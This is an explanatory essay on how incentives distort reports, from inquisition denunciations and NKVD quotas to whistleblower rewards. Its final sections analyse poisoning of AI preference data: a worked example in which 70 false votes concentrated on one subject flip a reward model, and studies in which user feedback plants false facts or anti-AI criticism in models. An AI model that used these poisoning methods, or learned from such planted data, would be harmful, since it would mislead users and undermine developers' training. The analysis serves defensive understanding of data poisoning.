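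Repeated accusations had some value as evidence. Inquisitors were reluctant to convict on the word of one witness, and the people who drew many accusations seem to have been prominent in the group. The researchers found a correlation of 0.88 between how central a person was in the heretical network and the number of denunciations against them, but they worked out the network from the same testimony, so this is not an independent check. They warn that the number of denunciations exaggerates the importance of the leading figures.

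The Giaveno villagers also started with distant targets, during the three days of grace, but further pressure pushed them towards naming those closest to them. A second interrogation multiplied the odds of denouncing a fellow worshipper by about 1.7 and the odds of denouncing a relative by about 3.6. The most likely explanation for both these and the Spanish figures is that people under mild pressure offer the names they least mind giving, such as the dead, the absent and near-strangers, and give up friends and family only when those names no longer satisfy the inquisitor. The Soria denouncers who came forward under the Edict of Grace were mostly still at the first stage.

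Keeping scores private did not rule out pressure either. The odds that a villager would name a particular person were more than four times as high if that person had already named the villager. This may have been revenge, although Estévez and colleagues note that groups of villagers may also have agreed to spread the blame among themselves.

### Quotas for the police

The people who collect reports also respond to incentives. On 30 July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the Soviet secret police (the NKVD), signed Order 00447 against former kulaks (better-off peasants), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". The order set the number of people each region was to shoot or imprison. The Moscow region was to shoot 5,000 people and send 30,000 to camps or prisons within four months (*Mass Repressions*, a translation of the order; Ezhov, 1937).

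Officially these figures were limits, but local officers could ask permission to exceed them. Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, describes many such requests from regional leaders, who feared that not asking would look like laziness or even hostility to the state. Their superiors judged them on whether they fulfilled the plan, according to VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*. The original plan called for 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms. Over sixteen months, the operation condemned 767,000 people, of whom the police shot 387,000, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*.

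The NKVD picked many of the victims from its own card indexes of former convicts, expelled party members and other suspects, so the operation did not depend on new denunciations. Officers got more names through interrogation. The order required them to uncover all the "criminal ties" of every person they arrested, and a 1934 law allowed a confession to replace other evidence. Under torture, prisoners named friends, colleagues and casual acquaintances. One minor official signed a confession to plotting Stalin's murder with people she had never met.

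A Muscovite investigator could reject a prisoner's story, and usually did. An NKVD officer with a quota had no reason to, because a false name counted toward the quota as much as a true one. The three-member panels that sentenced the accused never saw them, and the Leningrad panel condemned 658 people to death in one day. By 1938 some files held little more than a name, an address, a profession and a one-line charge. Gregory describes an officer in a remote Siberian town who complained that he could process only three cases a day, but still submitted 260 cases for execution in less than two weeks.

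Stalin may have been willing to accept innocent victims. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) model a ruler who has poor information about his enemies and show that he will knowingly punish people who are not his enemies. The quotas made Stalin's information even worse, because an officer who reported that his district had no enemies left would have been admitting that he had missed his target.

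### Jailhouse informants

Bergemann told Knowable Magazine that false reporting spreads only where authorities punish people with little investigation. Modern courts examine evidence far more carefully, but many still let prisoners gain from testifying. Bergemann considers plea bargains a clear case of the coercion model. In these deals, defendants give evidence against others for a shorter sentence. A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who testifies about what a fellow inmate supposedly said or did, often hoping for similar leniency.

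Joe David Padron received a life sentence for a murder in Corpus Christi, Texas, in 2004. The National Registry of Exonerations (2025), a database of overturned US convictions, records that he was exonerated in 2025 on evidence that jailhouse informants had testified falsely and that the only eyewitness to the shooting had identified the wrong man. The informants' false testimony and the eyewitness's honest mistake had both implicated Padron.

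Perjury or false accusation played a part in 72% of the 147 US exonerations in 2024, according to MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025). This figure covers every kind of accuser, including victims and police officers, so the share for jailhouse informants must be smaller. It also doesn't measure how often these informants lie, because the database leaves out cases in which they told the truth. The Muscovite files are better here because they include the reports that investigators believed.

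### Do rewards for whistleblowers produce false claims?

US financial regulators pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. Critics, many of them in Europe, say these rewards encourage people to invent accusations. Economists have mostly studied this concern with models. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) assumes that whistleblowers suffer personal losses when they report and that a reward may encourage false reports. Under these assumptions, the best reward does not always rise with the whistleblower's losses. In the model, paying whistleblowers is a better way to enforce the law than employing more police if the risk of false reports is low enough.

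Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, add a penalty for people who knowingly make false reports and a court that sometimes gets the verdict wrong. A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a whistleblower receives a reward $R$ if the court upholds the report and pays a penalty $S$ if it does not, and that retaliation by the employer costs $C$ either way. The court upholds a true report with probability $p$ and a false one with probability $e$. People will then make true reports but not false ones if

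$$\frac{(1-p)S + C}{p} \;<\; R \;<\; \frac{(1-e)S + C}{e}.$$

Suppose the penalty and the cost of retaliation are each $100,000. If the court upholds 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, any reward between $150,000 and $1.9 million works. If it upholds 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones, only rewards between about $233,000 and $400,000 work. If it cannot tell true reports from false ones, no reward works. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that rewards suit only countries with fairly accurate courts, and that larger rewards need heavier penalties for lying.

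A firm gains nothing by obeying the law if the court's standard of proof is so strict that employees never report, or so lax that they report guilty and innocent firms alike. Courts may also raise the standard when a witness stands to be paid, which is partly why officials in the US Justice Department's antitrust division opposed rewards. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, whom the paper quotes, warns that the prospect of a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. A penalty for deliberate lies would not deter these people, because they would believe their own accusations.

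Buccirossi and colleagues say that false reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes. But much of the praise for these programmes comes from the agencies that run them, which have a stake in how the programmes are judged. Laboratory studies have found that cash rewards increase whistleblowing, but one of the main studies did not allow participants to make false claims.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes an experiment that allowed false claims, although it offered protection from dismissal instead of cash. Participants in Hamburg played employers, employees, prosecutors and bystanders, who lost money if an employer broke a rule. Employers could gain by dismissing their less productive employees. Each employee decided in advance whether to report if the employer broke the rule and whether to report if the employer did not,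 so the researchers could count false claims exactly.

When the employer had done nothing wrong, less productive employees made a false claim in 23% of cases without protection and in 81% when any report protected them from dismissal. Among productive employees, whose jobs were safer, the rate rose from 14% to 38%. True reports also became more common, rising among less productive employees from 76% to 97% of the cases where the employer had done something wrong. But because of the false claims, the share of all reports that were correct fell from 71% to 58%.

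The prosecutors became more sceptical and investigated 65% of reports, down from 93%. They had good reason, since in the game an investigation was worth its cost only if the chance of wrongdoing was above two-thirds. With protection, 38% of wrongdoing went undetected, compared with 29% without it, and employers did not behave any better.

Mechtenberg and colleagues then compared two stricter rules. When protection required an investigation, less productive employees made false claims in 72% of the possible cases. When the investigation also had to prove wrongdoing, they did so in 19%, and employees reported real wrongdoing about as often as before. Under the rule requiring proof, 76% of reports were correct, more than without any protection. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both rules, well below the original 93%. They seem to have kept distrusting protected whistleblowers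 even after most of the reason to do so was gone.

The researchers expect fewer false claims outside the laboratory, because the participants faced no penalty for them, while a real employee might lose future job offers or the trust of colleagues. Requiring proof can leave truthful reporters waiting for a decision, which the experiment did not capture because its investigations gave an answer at once. In Germany, several courts refused to reverse the dismissal of a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer, and she had to take her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

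An authority that only counted reports would have called the protection in Hamburg a success, even though the extra reports came disproportionately from the employees most likely to lose their jobs and made wrongdoing harder to find. A company that pays people to rate AI answers and tracks only the number of ratings would make the same mistake. Checking each report for truth would have helped in Hamburg, but it would not have solved the problem in Soria. Even if every denunciation in those files was accurate, an inquisitor reading the early ones would have concluded that heresy was largely a matter of Jewish customs and that many of the heretics were dead. An inquisitor reading the later ones would have concluded that heresy was mostly something else and that the heretics were neighbors of the people who reported them.

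## How far can an unchecked report be believed?

The prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment had to judge, before anyone had investigated a report, how likely it was to be true. That likelihood depends on the base rate, the share of offenders in the population, and on how often people report the guilty and how often they report the innocent.

Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 people in a town are offenders, and that someone reports 20% of the offenders and 0.2% of the innocent. The police receive 200 reports about offenders and 198 about innocent people, so about half the reports are right. An offender is a hundred times as likely as an innocent person to be reported, but innocent people outnumber offenders by 99 to one, which almost cancels that difference.

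Bayes' rule puts the calculation in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{innocent})} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.20}{0.002} = \frac{100}{99}.$$

The second ratio, here 100, measures how informative a report is. If false reports double, so that 0.4% of innocent people are reported, the ratio falls to 50 and only 34% of reports are right. Few residents would notice the change, because 99.6% of innocent people would still not be reported. The base rate matters just as much. If only one person in a thousand is an offender and the ratio is still 100, 9% of reports are right.

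A publicity campaign that doubles both true and false reports leaves the ratio at 100, so the police get more names, but each report is no more credible than before.

An authority rarely knows these rates, and they vary between groups of reporters. In Muscovy, for example, prisoners' reports deserved much less belief than free people's. To learn the rates, someone has to investigate a sample of reports or estimate each reporter's accuracy from how often reporters agree.

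### A second report

If a second person independently reports the same resident, the odds of guilt rise by another factor of 100, to 10,000 to 99, and the accusation is 99% likely to be true. In the town of 100,000, about 40 offenders and fewer than one innocent person would receive two such reports. "Independently" means that among guilty residents, and among innocent ones, a first report does not make a second more likely.

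A copied report adds no evidence. A neighbour who only repeats a claim she has heard would repeat it whether or not it was true, so her report multiplies the odds of the claim by one.

Even occasional copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose the second neighbour repeats the first report 10% of the time regardless of the truth, and otherwise judges for herself. She then has a 28% chance of reporting a guilty person and about a 10% chance of reporting an innocent one. Her report multiplies the odds of guilt by only 2.75, so the accusation is 74% likely to be true, compared with 99% if she never copied. Copying has this effect because false reports are otherwise so rare that a few copied ones can easily outnumber them.

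People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for instance if they share a grudge or were misled by the same event. In Giaveno, villagers under pressure mostly repeated names the inquisitor already had, so dozens of denunciations of one man were much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would have been.

### When everyone knows that one accuser is not enough

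An authority might respond by requiring two accusers. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, built a model in which this requirement makes accusations less informative. An employer can commit up to two offences, each of which a different employee would see. The employees decide at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to accuse the employer. Each wants to see an offence punished but suffers retaliation or stigma if the accusation fails, and may also have a private grudge or loyalty. A judge convicts if the employer is likely enough to have committed at least one offence.

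When the punishment is severe, the judge ends up convicting only if both employees accuse the employer. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the employer would not risk any offence. But a judge who knew this would not believe the accusations, so the judge would not keep convicting on only one.

When conviction requires two accusers, each employee has to guess whether the other will speak up. The employer can commit one offence and leave only one honest witness. That witness can infer that the colleague probably saw nothing and will probably keep quiet, which discourages the witness from reporting. An employee who saw nothing has more reason to expect the colleague to speak up, so one with a grudge becomes more willing to make a false accusation.

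In the model, an employee makes an accusation if their wish to see the employer acquitted is below a cutoff. The cutoff is higher for someone who saw an offence, and the gap between the two cutoffs is

$$b - \frac{c}{q}\left(\frac{1}{Q_1} - \frac{1}{Q_0}\right),$$

where $b$ is how much the employee cares about punishing an offence, $c$ is the cost of a failed accusation and $q$ is the chance that two accusations lead to a conviction. $Q_1$ is the chance that the colleague makes an accusation, given that this employee saw an offence, and $Q_0$ is the same chance given that this employee saw nothing. If the two chances are equal, the gap is $b$. With $b$ and $c$ both equal to 1 and $q$ equal to one half, lowering $Q_1$ from 50% to 45% while $Q_0$ stays at 50% shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.56.

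As the punishment becomes more severe, the gap shrinks towards zero and the judge learns almost nothing from accusations. Two accusations can then lead to a conviction only if the judge was nearly convinced beforehand. If the judge requires 90% certainty, the employer commits an offence almost 90% of the time in this extreme case. With more witnesses, each one is more likely to accuse the employer, but their reports together contain less information.

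Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each charge separately, as criminal courts usually do. A second accusation then no longer helps to prove the first, so witnesses don't have to guess what their colleagues will do. However, some people who are almost certainly guilty go free. If a defendant has almost certainly committed one of two offences, but each is only 49.5% likely, a court that requires more than 50% for a specific charge must acquit. The same court would convict someone whose only charge was 51% likely. A milder punishment can also make reports more informative, because the judge may then convict on one accusation. But the employers who still offend tend to commit both offences.

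Requiring two accusers is still the best rule if many people are ready to make false accusations or if the authority will tolerate only a few wrongful convictions. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in a later version of the paper, found this by looking for the rule that minimises the expected number of crimes while limiting the share of convictions that are wrongful. The two-accuser rule prevents second offences, but guilty and innocent employers face almost the same chance of conviction under it.

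All of this assumes that offenders and witnesses know the rule and plan around it. Someone who offends on impulse won't stop at one victim for tactical reasons, and nobody can adapt to a requirement the authority has kept secret. In those cases the simple Bayes calculation is a better guide, if the reports are independent.

### Retaliation and deliberate noise

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how retaliation can silence a witness. In its model, one person can report a possible wrongdoer to an authority that cannot verify the report. The wrongdoer may never see the report, but does see whether the authority acts.

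If the authority inspects only after a complaint, every inspection reveals that the witness complained. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness after any inspection, and never has to carry out the threat if it works, because there is no inspection if the witness stays silent. Suppose the authority also inspects 20% of the time when nobody has complained. To keep the threat credible, the wrongdoer then has to punish a silent witness one time in five, which is a burden on the wrongdoer and makes silence less attractive to the witness. An authority may therefore receive more complaints if its inspections depend less on them.

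Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath tested a related idea at one of Bangladesh's largest clothing manufacturers, where senior managers suspected that they knew of only a small part of the mistreatment on the factory floor. A 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers, cited in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024), supports their suspicion. In that survey, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. One incident can have many witnesses, but the gap is still large.

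In 2021 interviewers phoned 2,245 workers at two of the company's denim factories and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About 80% of the workers were women, and more than 90% of managers were men. The researchers randomly divided the workers into nine groups. Some workers answered ordinary yes-or-no questions. Others heard that the system would record every "yes" correctly but would change some "no" answers to "yes", so that at least one in five recorded answers would be "yes". A worker who answered "yes" could later deny it and blame the system. The researchers call this method hard garbling.

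Older methods asked people to add the noise themselves, for instance by privately rolling a die to decide whether to answer the sensitive question. Many respondents ignored the instructions and gave the safest answer. With hard garbling, the software adds the noise, and the researchers can remove its effect from the totals. If a share $p$ of workers say "yes" and the system changes 20% of the "no" answers, the recorded share is

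$$y = p + 0.2(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{y - 0.2}{0.8}.$$

If 26% of the recorded answers are "yes", for example, about 7.5% of workers actually said "yes".

| Type of harassment | Reported in the control group | Estimated increase from hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

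In a recent abstract, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report these increases as 45%, 290% and 271%. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the standard errors are about two percentage points. The true increase for physical harassment could plausibly be between about one and eight percentage points.

Nobody checked whether the additional complaints were true. The researchers interpret them as a sign that workers felt safer telling the truth, but the same protection would have covered a worker who wanted to harm an innocent supervisor. Boudreau and colleagues warn that such false reports could become more common over time, and that managers might respond to the noise with harsher retaliation. A company running the system for years would find it hard to tell whether a fall in complaints meant better behaviour or more fear.

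The noise also limits what the company can do with an individual answer. If 7.5% of workers complained but 26% of answers were recorded as complaints, only about 29% of the recorded complaints were actually made. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests mild responses, such as sending a manager to a training seminar or making a yearly review more thorough. Firing someone would require further investigation.

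Waiting for a second complaint before acting would have missed most of the victims. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, 72% of production teams had at least one worker who reported threats, and 40% had at least one who reported sexual harassment. But only 17% of the teams with a report of threats had a second one, and only 8% of the teams with a report of sexual harassment did, according to VoxDev. If supervisors had threatened workers at random, about 38% of the affected teams of seven would have had a second victim.

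This is what we would expect if supervisors held back after the first victim, as the employer does in Pei and Strulovici's model. But the evidence is weak, because the team estimates come from only 112 teams. In an earlier draft, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) counted all types of harassment together and estimated that 57% of affected teams had a second report, which is close to what chance would produce. Victims therefore look less isolated if different types of complaint about the same supervisor can support one another.

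### Penalties and anonymity

An authority can also try to change who comes forward by punishing false reports or by hiding reporters' names. Either measure makes reports more credible only if it raises the ratio of true reports to false ones. The table applies invented effects of these measures to the town of 100,000 people.

| Measure and its assumed effect | Reports about offenders | Reports about innocent people | Share that are right |
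|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 200 | 198 | 50% |
| A penalty halves both kinds of report | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| A penalty deters 25% of true reports and 75% of false ones | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Anonymity doubles true reports and quadruples false ones | 400 | 792 | 34% |
| Anonymity doubles true reports and raises false ones by half | 400 | 297 | 57% |

The penalty in the second row does not make reports more credible. It prevents false reports against 99 innocent people but also leaves 100 offenders unreported. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to people after they are reported. Missing the offenders may be worse if the police can investigate cheaply and discreetly, but the false reports may do more harm if the police arrest people before investigating.

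A penalty for lying works best when the authority can tell a lie from a true report it failed to prove. Otherwise, honest reporters have to fear punishment too, and a careful liar may have less to fear than a frightened witness with no evidence. Punishing only reports shown to be knowingly false protects honest reporters better, but it will catch few liars. Pei and Strulovici's main findings about corroboration also hold if the authority sometimes exposes and punishes false accusers, so penalties do not remove the problem of witnesses guessing what others will do.

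Anonymity protects truthful reporters from retaliation and liars from blame. Pei and Strulovici consider a system that reveals accusations only if both witnesses make one. A lone accuser is then safe, but so is anyone who makes a false accusation out of a grudge, so there are fewer missed offences but more false accusations. In their model with a single witness, a small risk of retaliation makes reports more informative when the punishment for the offence is severe, because people who saw nothing are less willing to take that risk.

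It is uncertain how much anonymity matters in practice. Anonymous reports were rare in Mann's Düsseldorf sample, so most people with private grudges were willing to be identified to the police. In Bangladesh, some interviewers left out the questions about workers' supervisors and production teams. The 2022 draft by Boudreau and colleagues found that this raised reports of physical harassment by 279%, but González Torres and colleagues now conclude that it did not increase reporting. The interviewers had promised all the workers confidentiality, so leaving out a few questions may not have made the workers feel much safer.

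### A pensioner and the Soviet farm managers

*Whistleblower or Troublemaker?* (Harrison, 2008) uses Communist Party archives to reconstruct a case in which both measures failed. Nikolaenko, a disabled pensioner, lived near Denau in Soviet Uzbekistan. He wrote letters accusing the local collective farm's managers, and the party officials who protected them, of various abuses. Newspapers published three of the letters between 1954 and 1958. In March 1958 the farm's chairman had Nikolaenko's allotment and orchard ploughed up.

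A local officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, then collected statements from farm workers who had met Nikolaenko over the years. They said he had threatened to kill them or people they knew. One said the threat came "roughly, in August 1955", and another claimed that he had fired a rifle at a group of people in 1951. The police arrested Nikolaenko in May, and the prosecutor charged him with planning to murder several officials.

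The statements were weaker corroboration than their number suggested, because the same officer had gathered them all after joining the farm chairman in trying to provoke Nikolaenko into a fistfight. A higher court twice threw out the case because the witnesses all had an interest in it and some of the other allegations were obviously false. The prosecutor then sent Nikolaenko to a psychiatric clinic in Tashkent, where the doctors found no reason to keep him and released him in December. Harrison argues that the plan failed because it needed the help of people outside the district's circle of friends and colleagues.

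Nobody tested Nikolaenko's own claims thoroughly until 1959, when the party's control committee in Moscow sent an investigator named Fedorenko. He read the files, interviewed the main people involved and checked official statements against what had happened. Uzbek party leaders had told Moscow that they had ordered the farm to take back an agronomist it had dismissed, and that this had settled the matter. Fedorenko found that the farm had never taken back the agronomist, who had to leave the district.

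He also found that officials had punished a farm worker for "slander" after the worker accused the chairman of selling livestock to friends and relatives. Fedorenko easily established that the accusation was true. The worker had received the penalty for false reports despite telling the truth, because the people who decided what was false sided with the chairman.

Anonymous letters had also failed. Their writers had told Moscow that local leaders were hiding more than ten thousand acres of cotton fields a year to make their yields look higher, and that the leaders had won state decorations for those yields. Moscow sent the letters back to the district for investigation. The district passed them to the Denau party committee, whose secretary had taken part in the fraud, and the committee filed them away.

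Fedorenko learned more about Nikolaenko's accuracy than about his motives. In one letter, Nikolaenko pointed out that the farm's deputy chairman came from a family of deported kulaks. Nikolaenko may have helped to dispossess that family in the 1930s, though Fedorenko could not confirm this. Harrison thinks that Moscow took Nikolaenko's side mainly because the men he accused were cheating the state.

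Most complainants had little hope of such an investigation. In 1975 the party's Central Committee and the three biggest Moscow newspapers received more than 7,000 letters on an average working day. Harrison also cites the researcher Nicholas Lampert, who followed 70 cases that the national press covered between 1979 and 1983. The authorities penalised 64 of the 80 people accused, but 39 of the 66 complainants also suffered dismissal, ostracism or other reprisals. The press chose which cases to publish, so we cannot infer from these figures how many Soviet complaints were true. They suggest that a complainant could be right, win national attention and still suffer reprisals for speaking up.

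## How much damage can a few false labels do?

Fedorenko could compare Nikolaenko's letters with what had happened on the farm, but a developer with thousands of preference comparisons can seldom check them one by one. The developer fits a model to the whole collection, so a single false label hardly matters. The harm from a few dozen or a few hundred false labels depends largely on whether they are scattered across the data or concentrated on one subject.

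### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a slip of the finger or a software fault reverses each recorded choice with probability $e$. The data will show A if the rater chose A and nothing went wrong, or if the rater chose B and the fault reversed it. The probability of a recorded A is therefore

$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

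If $p$ is 80% and $e$ is 10%, A gets 74% of the recorded choices, the same share it would get if 20 raters in 100 clicked at random.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, an answer that most raters prefer also wins in the recorded data. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons a developer needs to be equally confident that A is ahead, as a multiple of the number needed with clean data.

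| Choices reversed at random | Recorded share for A | Fitted score gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38.5 |

A developer can therefore overcome random errors by collecting more data, although this becomes expensive as $e$ approaches one half.

The formula holds only if every choice is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the subject and whichever answer the rater chose. Many honest mistakes don't meet this condition. Raters who reward confident but wrong answers all err in the same direction, so hiring more of them produces more of the same error. Deliberate errors don't meet it either. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) observe in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that most research on robust preference training addresses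 random noise or shifts in the data, while an attacker can choose which labels to flip.

### Seventy false votes

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern the safety record of one small company. Raters favour an accurate answer over a flattering but inaccurate one by 80 to 20. The company's owner then submits 70 false votes for the flattering answer, which make up 0.7% of the new total of 10,070 comparisons. The flattering answer now leads by 90 to 80, and the fitted score gap goes from 1.39 points in favour of the accurate answer to 0.12 points against it.

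If a fault had reversed 0.7% of the original choices at random, it would on average have affected fewer than one of the comparisons about this company. The accurate answer's expected share would have fallen from 80% to 79.6%.

If a share $p$ of the $n$ honest comparisons on a subject favors the accurate answer, an attacker needs slightly more than $(2p-1)n$ extra votes to reverse the result, or more than 60 in this example. This number does not depend on the size of the rest of the data set. If the developer collected another 990,000 comparisons about other things, the same 70 votes would still reverse the result, and they would make up 0.007% of the data. An attacker who can change existing votes needs only 31, because each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

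A spot check could easily miss the problem. If the developer examined a random sample of 200 of the 10,070 comparisons, it would have about a one in four chance of finding none of the false votes. Finding one or two would not look alarming, since honest raters make mistakes too. The false votes stand out only if the developer checks this subject separately, because they make up 41% of the votes on it.

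The example is too simple in one respect, because a reward model does not count votes separately for each subject. Honest votes on similar companies might count against the false ones, but the false ones might also affect other subjects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment in which reward models learned from 1,000 synthetic comparisons that favoured harmful advice on subjects such as medicine, law and home safety. The reward models then also preferred harmful answers when the questions were general. A control model that had learned a harmless preference about politeness did not carry it over like this. Language models trained on the same comparisons showed a much weaker preference for harmful answers than the reward models. The experiment suggests that counting votes by subject can understate the damage, but it does not establish how few false votes would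 be enough to affect other subjects.

### What an ordinary user can do

The owner in the example could choose which answers to vote on, but a real chatbot user can vote only on what the chatbot produces. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a serious restriction by simulating a user who could only write prompts and click thumbs up or down. Because a chatbot's answers vary, such a user can sometimes get it to produce a false statement and then reward it for doing so.

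The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, a method that uses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating on each individual response. In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and were about things that do not exist, such as a jungle animal called a wag. The researchers then showed the model pairs of statements, one false and one acceptable, and counted how often it gave the false one a higher probability.

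| False content | Training examples | Poisoned share | False statement favoured without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things, attacker only prompts and votes | 2,000 | 10% | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| Invented things, attacker also writes the answers | 2,000 | 10% | 5% | 97% |
| Financial news | 3,000 | 33% | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news, more honest data | 11,000 | 9% | 32% | 73% |
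| Insecure program code | 5,000 | 40% | 0% to 3% | 53% |

The lower of the two results in the first row comes from a simpler version of the attack. In all these tests, the model's score on a short general-knowledge exam barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

The financial news consisted of four false headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Hilel and colleagues trained the model 60 times on each headline for every mixture of poisoned and ordinary feedback. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to 2,000 ordinary ones raised the model's preference for the false headline by 58 percentage points. Using 10,000 ordinary examples instead, five times as many, reduced the increase by less than a third, to 41 points.

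This is what we would expect from the 70-vote example. None of the ordinary feedback concerned the false headlines, so the poisoned votes had no honest votes to outweigh. The ordinary examples also came from a public data set that the model had already trained on, so it probably learned little more from them. A company whose users often ask about share prices would have honest feedback on that subject, which might protect it better.

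The study has other limits, most of which Hilel and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one fairly small model on a handful of false claims, and commercial developers may already filter out this kind of feedback. A single user would also have had to supply a tenth of all the feedback in the main test and 2,000 of the 5,000 examples in the insecure code test, which is a lot for one person. If the effect depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes, a determined user could manage a few hundred, but a popular chatbot would be much harder to influence if it depends on their share of the feedback. The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* resolves one earlier doubt by reporting that the attack works with DPO as well as KTO.

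### Preferring an answer without giving it

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured both whether a model favours one statement over another and whether it writes the favoured statement itself. They used DPO to train two models on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, 10% of which they had poisoned. In each poisoned comparison, the response labelled better criticised AI although the user had not asked for an opinion, while the other gave similar information without the criticism.

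| | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned comparisons where the model favours the planted answer, before training | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after training | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get a negative answer, before training | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after training | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned the planted preference almost perfectly, but it only partly changed what they wrote. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of two answers, and making the rejected answer rarer does this just as well as making the chosen one more common. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the rejected one with one in ten thousand. If training cuts the rejected answer's probability to one in a hundred million, the chosen answer becomes a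 hundred times as likely as the rejected one, but the model still almost never writes the chosen answer.

The same caveat applies to the results for the invented animal, because a choice between two statements also measures relative preference. A result of 65% does not mean that 65% of the people who ask about wags would read about a jungle animal. Hilel and colleagues say the model sometimes used the planted facts in very different contexts, but their percentages don't measure how often.

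Poisoned data had a stronger effect when Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate the poisoned answers directly. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of new test cases. Most of those tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a false vote between two answers has less effect than a false example of how to answer.

Even 7% could matter to a company with millions of users. The developer would have had little reason to suspect that the data was poisoned, because the same training raised Qwen's helpfulness score from 58.2% to 76.5%.

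### How many false votes are enough?

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied this question mathematically in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the training process and can invent suitable pairs of answers. The attacker adds comparisons to a clean data set until the trained model behaves almost exactly as the attacker wants across the whole range of prompts.

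For both RLHF and DPO, they derive a number of poisoned comparisons that is enough for the attack to succeed, and this number grows in proportion to the clean data. In one version of the RLHF result, where each comparison concerns single answers and the target reward model's parameters form a vector of length one, the number is at least seven poisoned comparisons for every clean one. An attacker who had to supply that many would be easy to notice.

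Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise the proof as showing that an attacker needs numerous poisoned comparisons. That goes too far, because a number that is enough may be more than is necessary. Nika and colleagues do also give a minimum for attacks on DPO:

$$\hat{n} \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(\lVert \theta^{\dagger} - \theta_{\mu} \rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^{2} \right\rceil - \bar{n}.$$

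Here $\hat{n}$ is the number of poisoned comparisons and $\bar{n}$ the number of clean ones. The term $\lVert \theta^{\dagger} - \theta_{\mu} \rVert$ is the distance between the target model's parameters and the starting model's, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The attacker will tolerate an error of $\epsilon'$, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28.

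Suppose $\lambda$ is 100, the distance is 5 and the tolerated error is negligible. The first term is then about 9,000. With 2,000 clean comparisons, the attacker needs at least 7,000 poisoned ones. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the minimum is negative, so the formula gives no useful lower limit. The formula subtracts the number of clean comparisons because they might already pull the model towards the target. The proof therefore shows that an attacker sometimes needs a large poisoned set, chiefly when the target is far from the starting model and the clean data set is small, but it does not show that large data sets are safe.

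It doesn't conflict with the 70 votes either. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole and has to contend with the honest data on every subject, whereas the company's owner has to outweigh only 100 comparisons.

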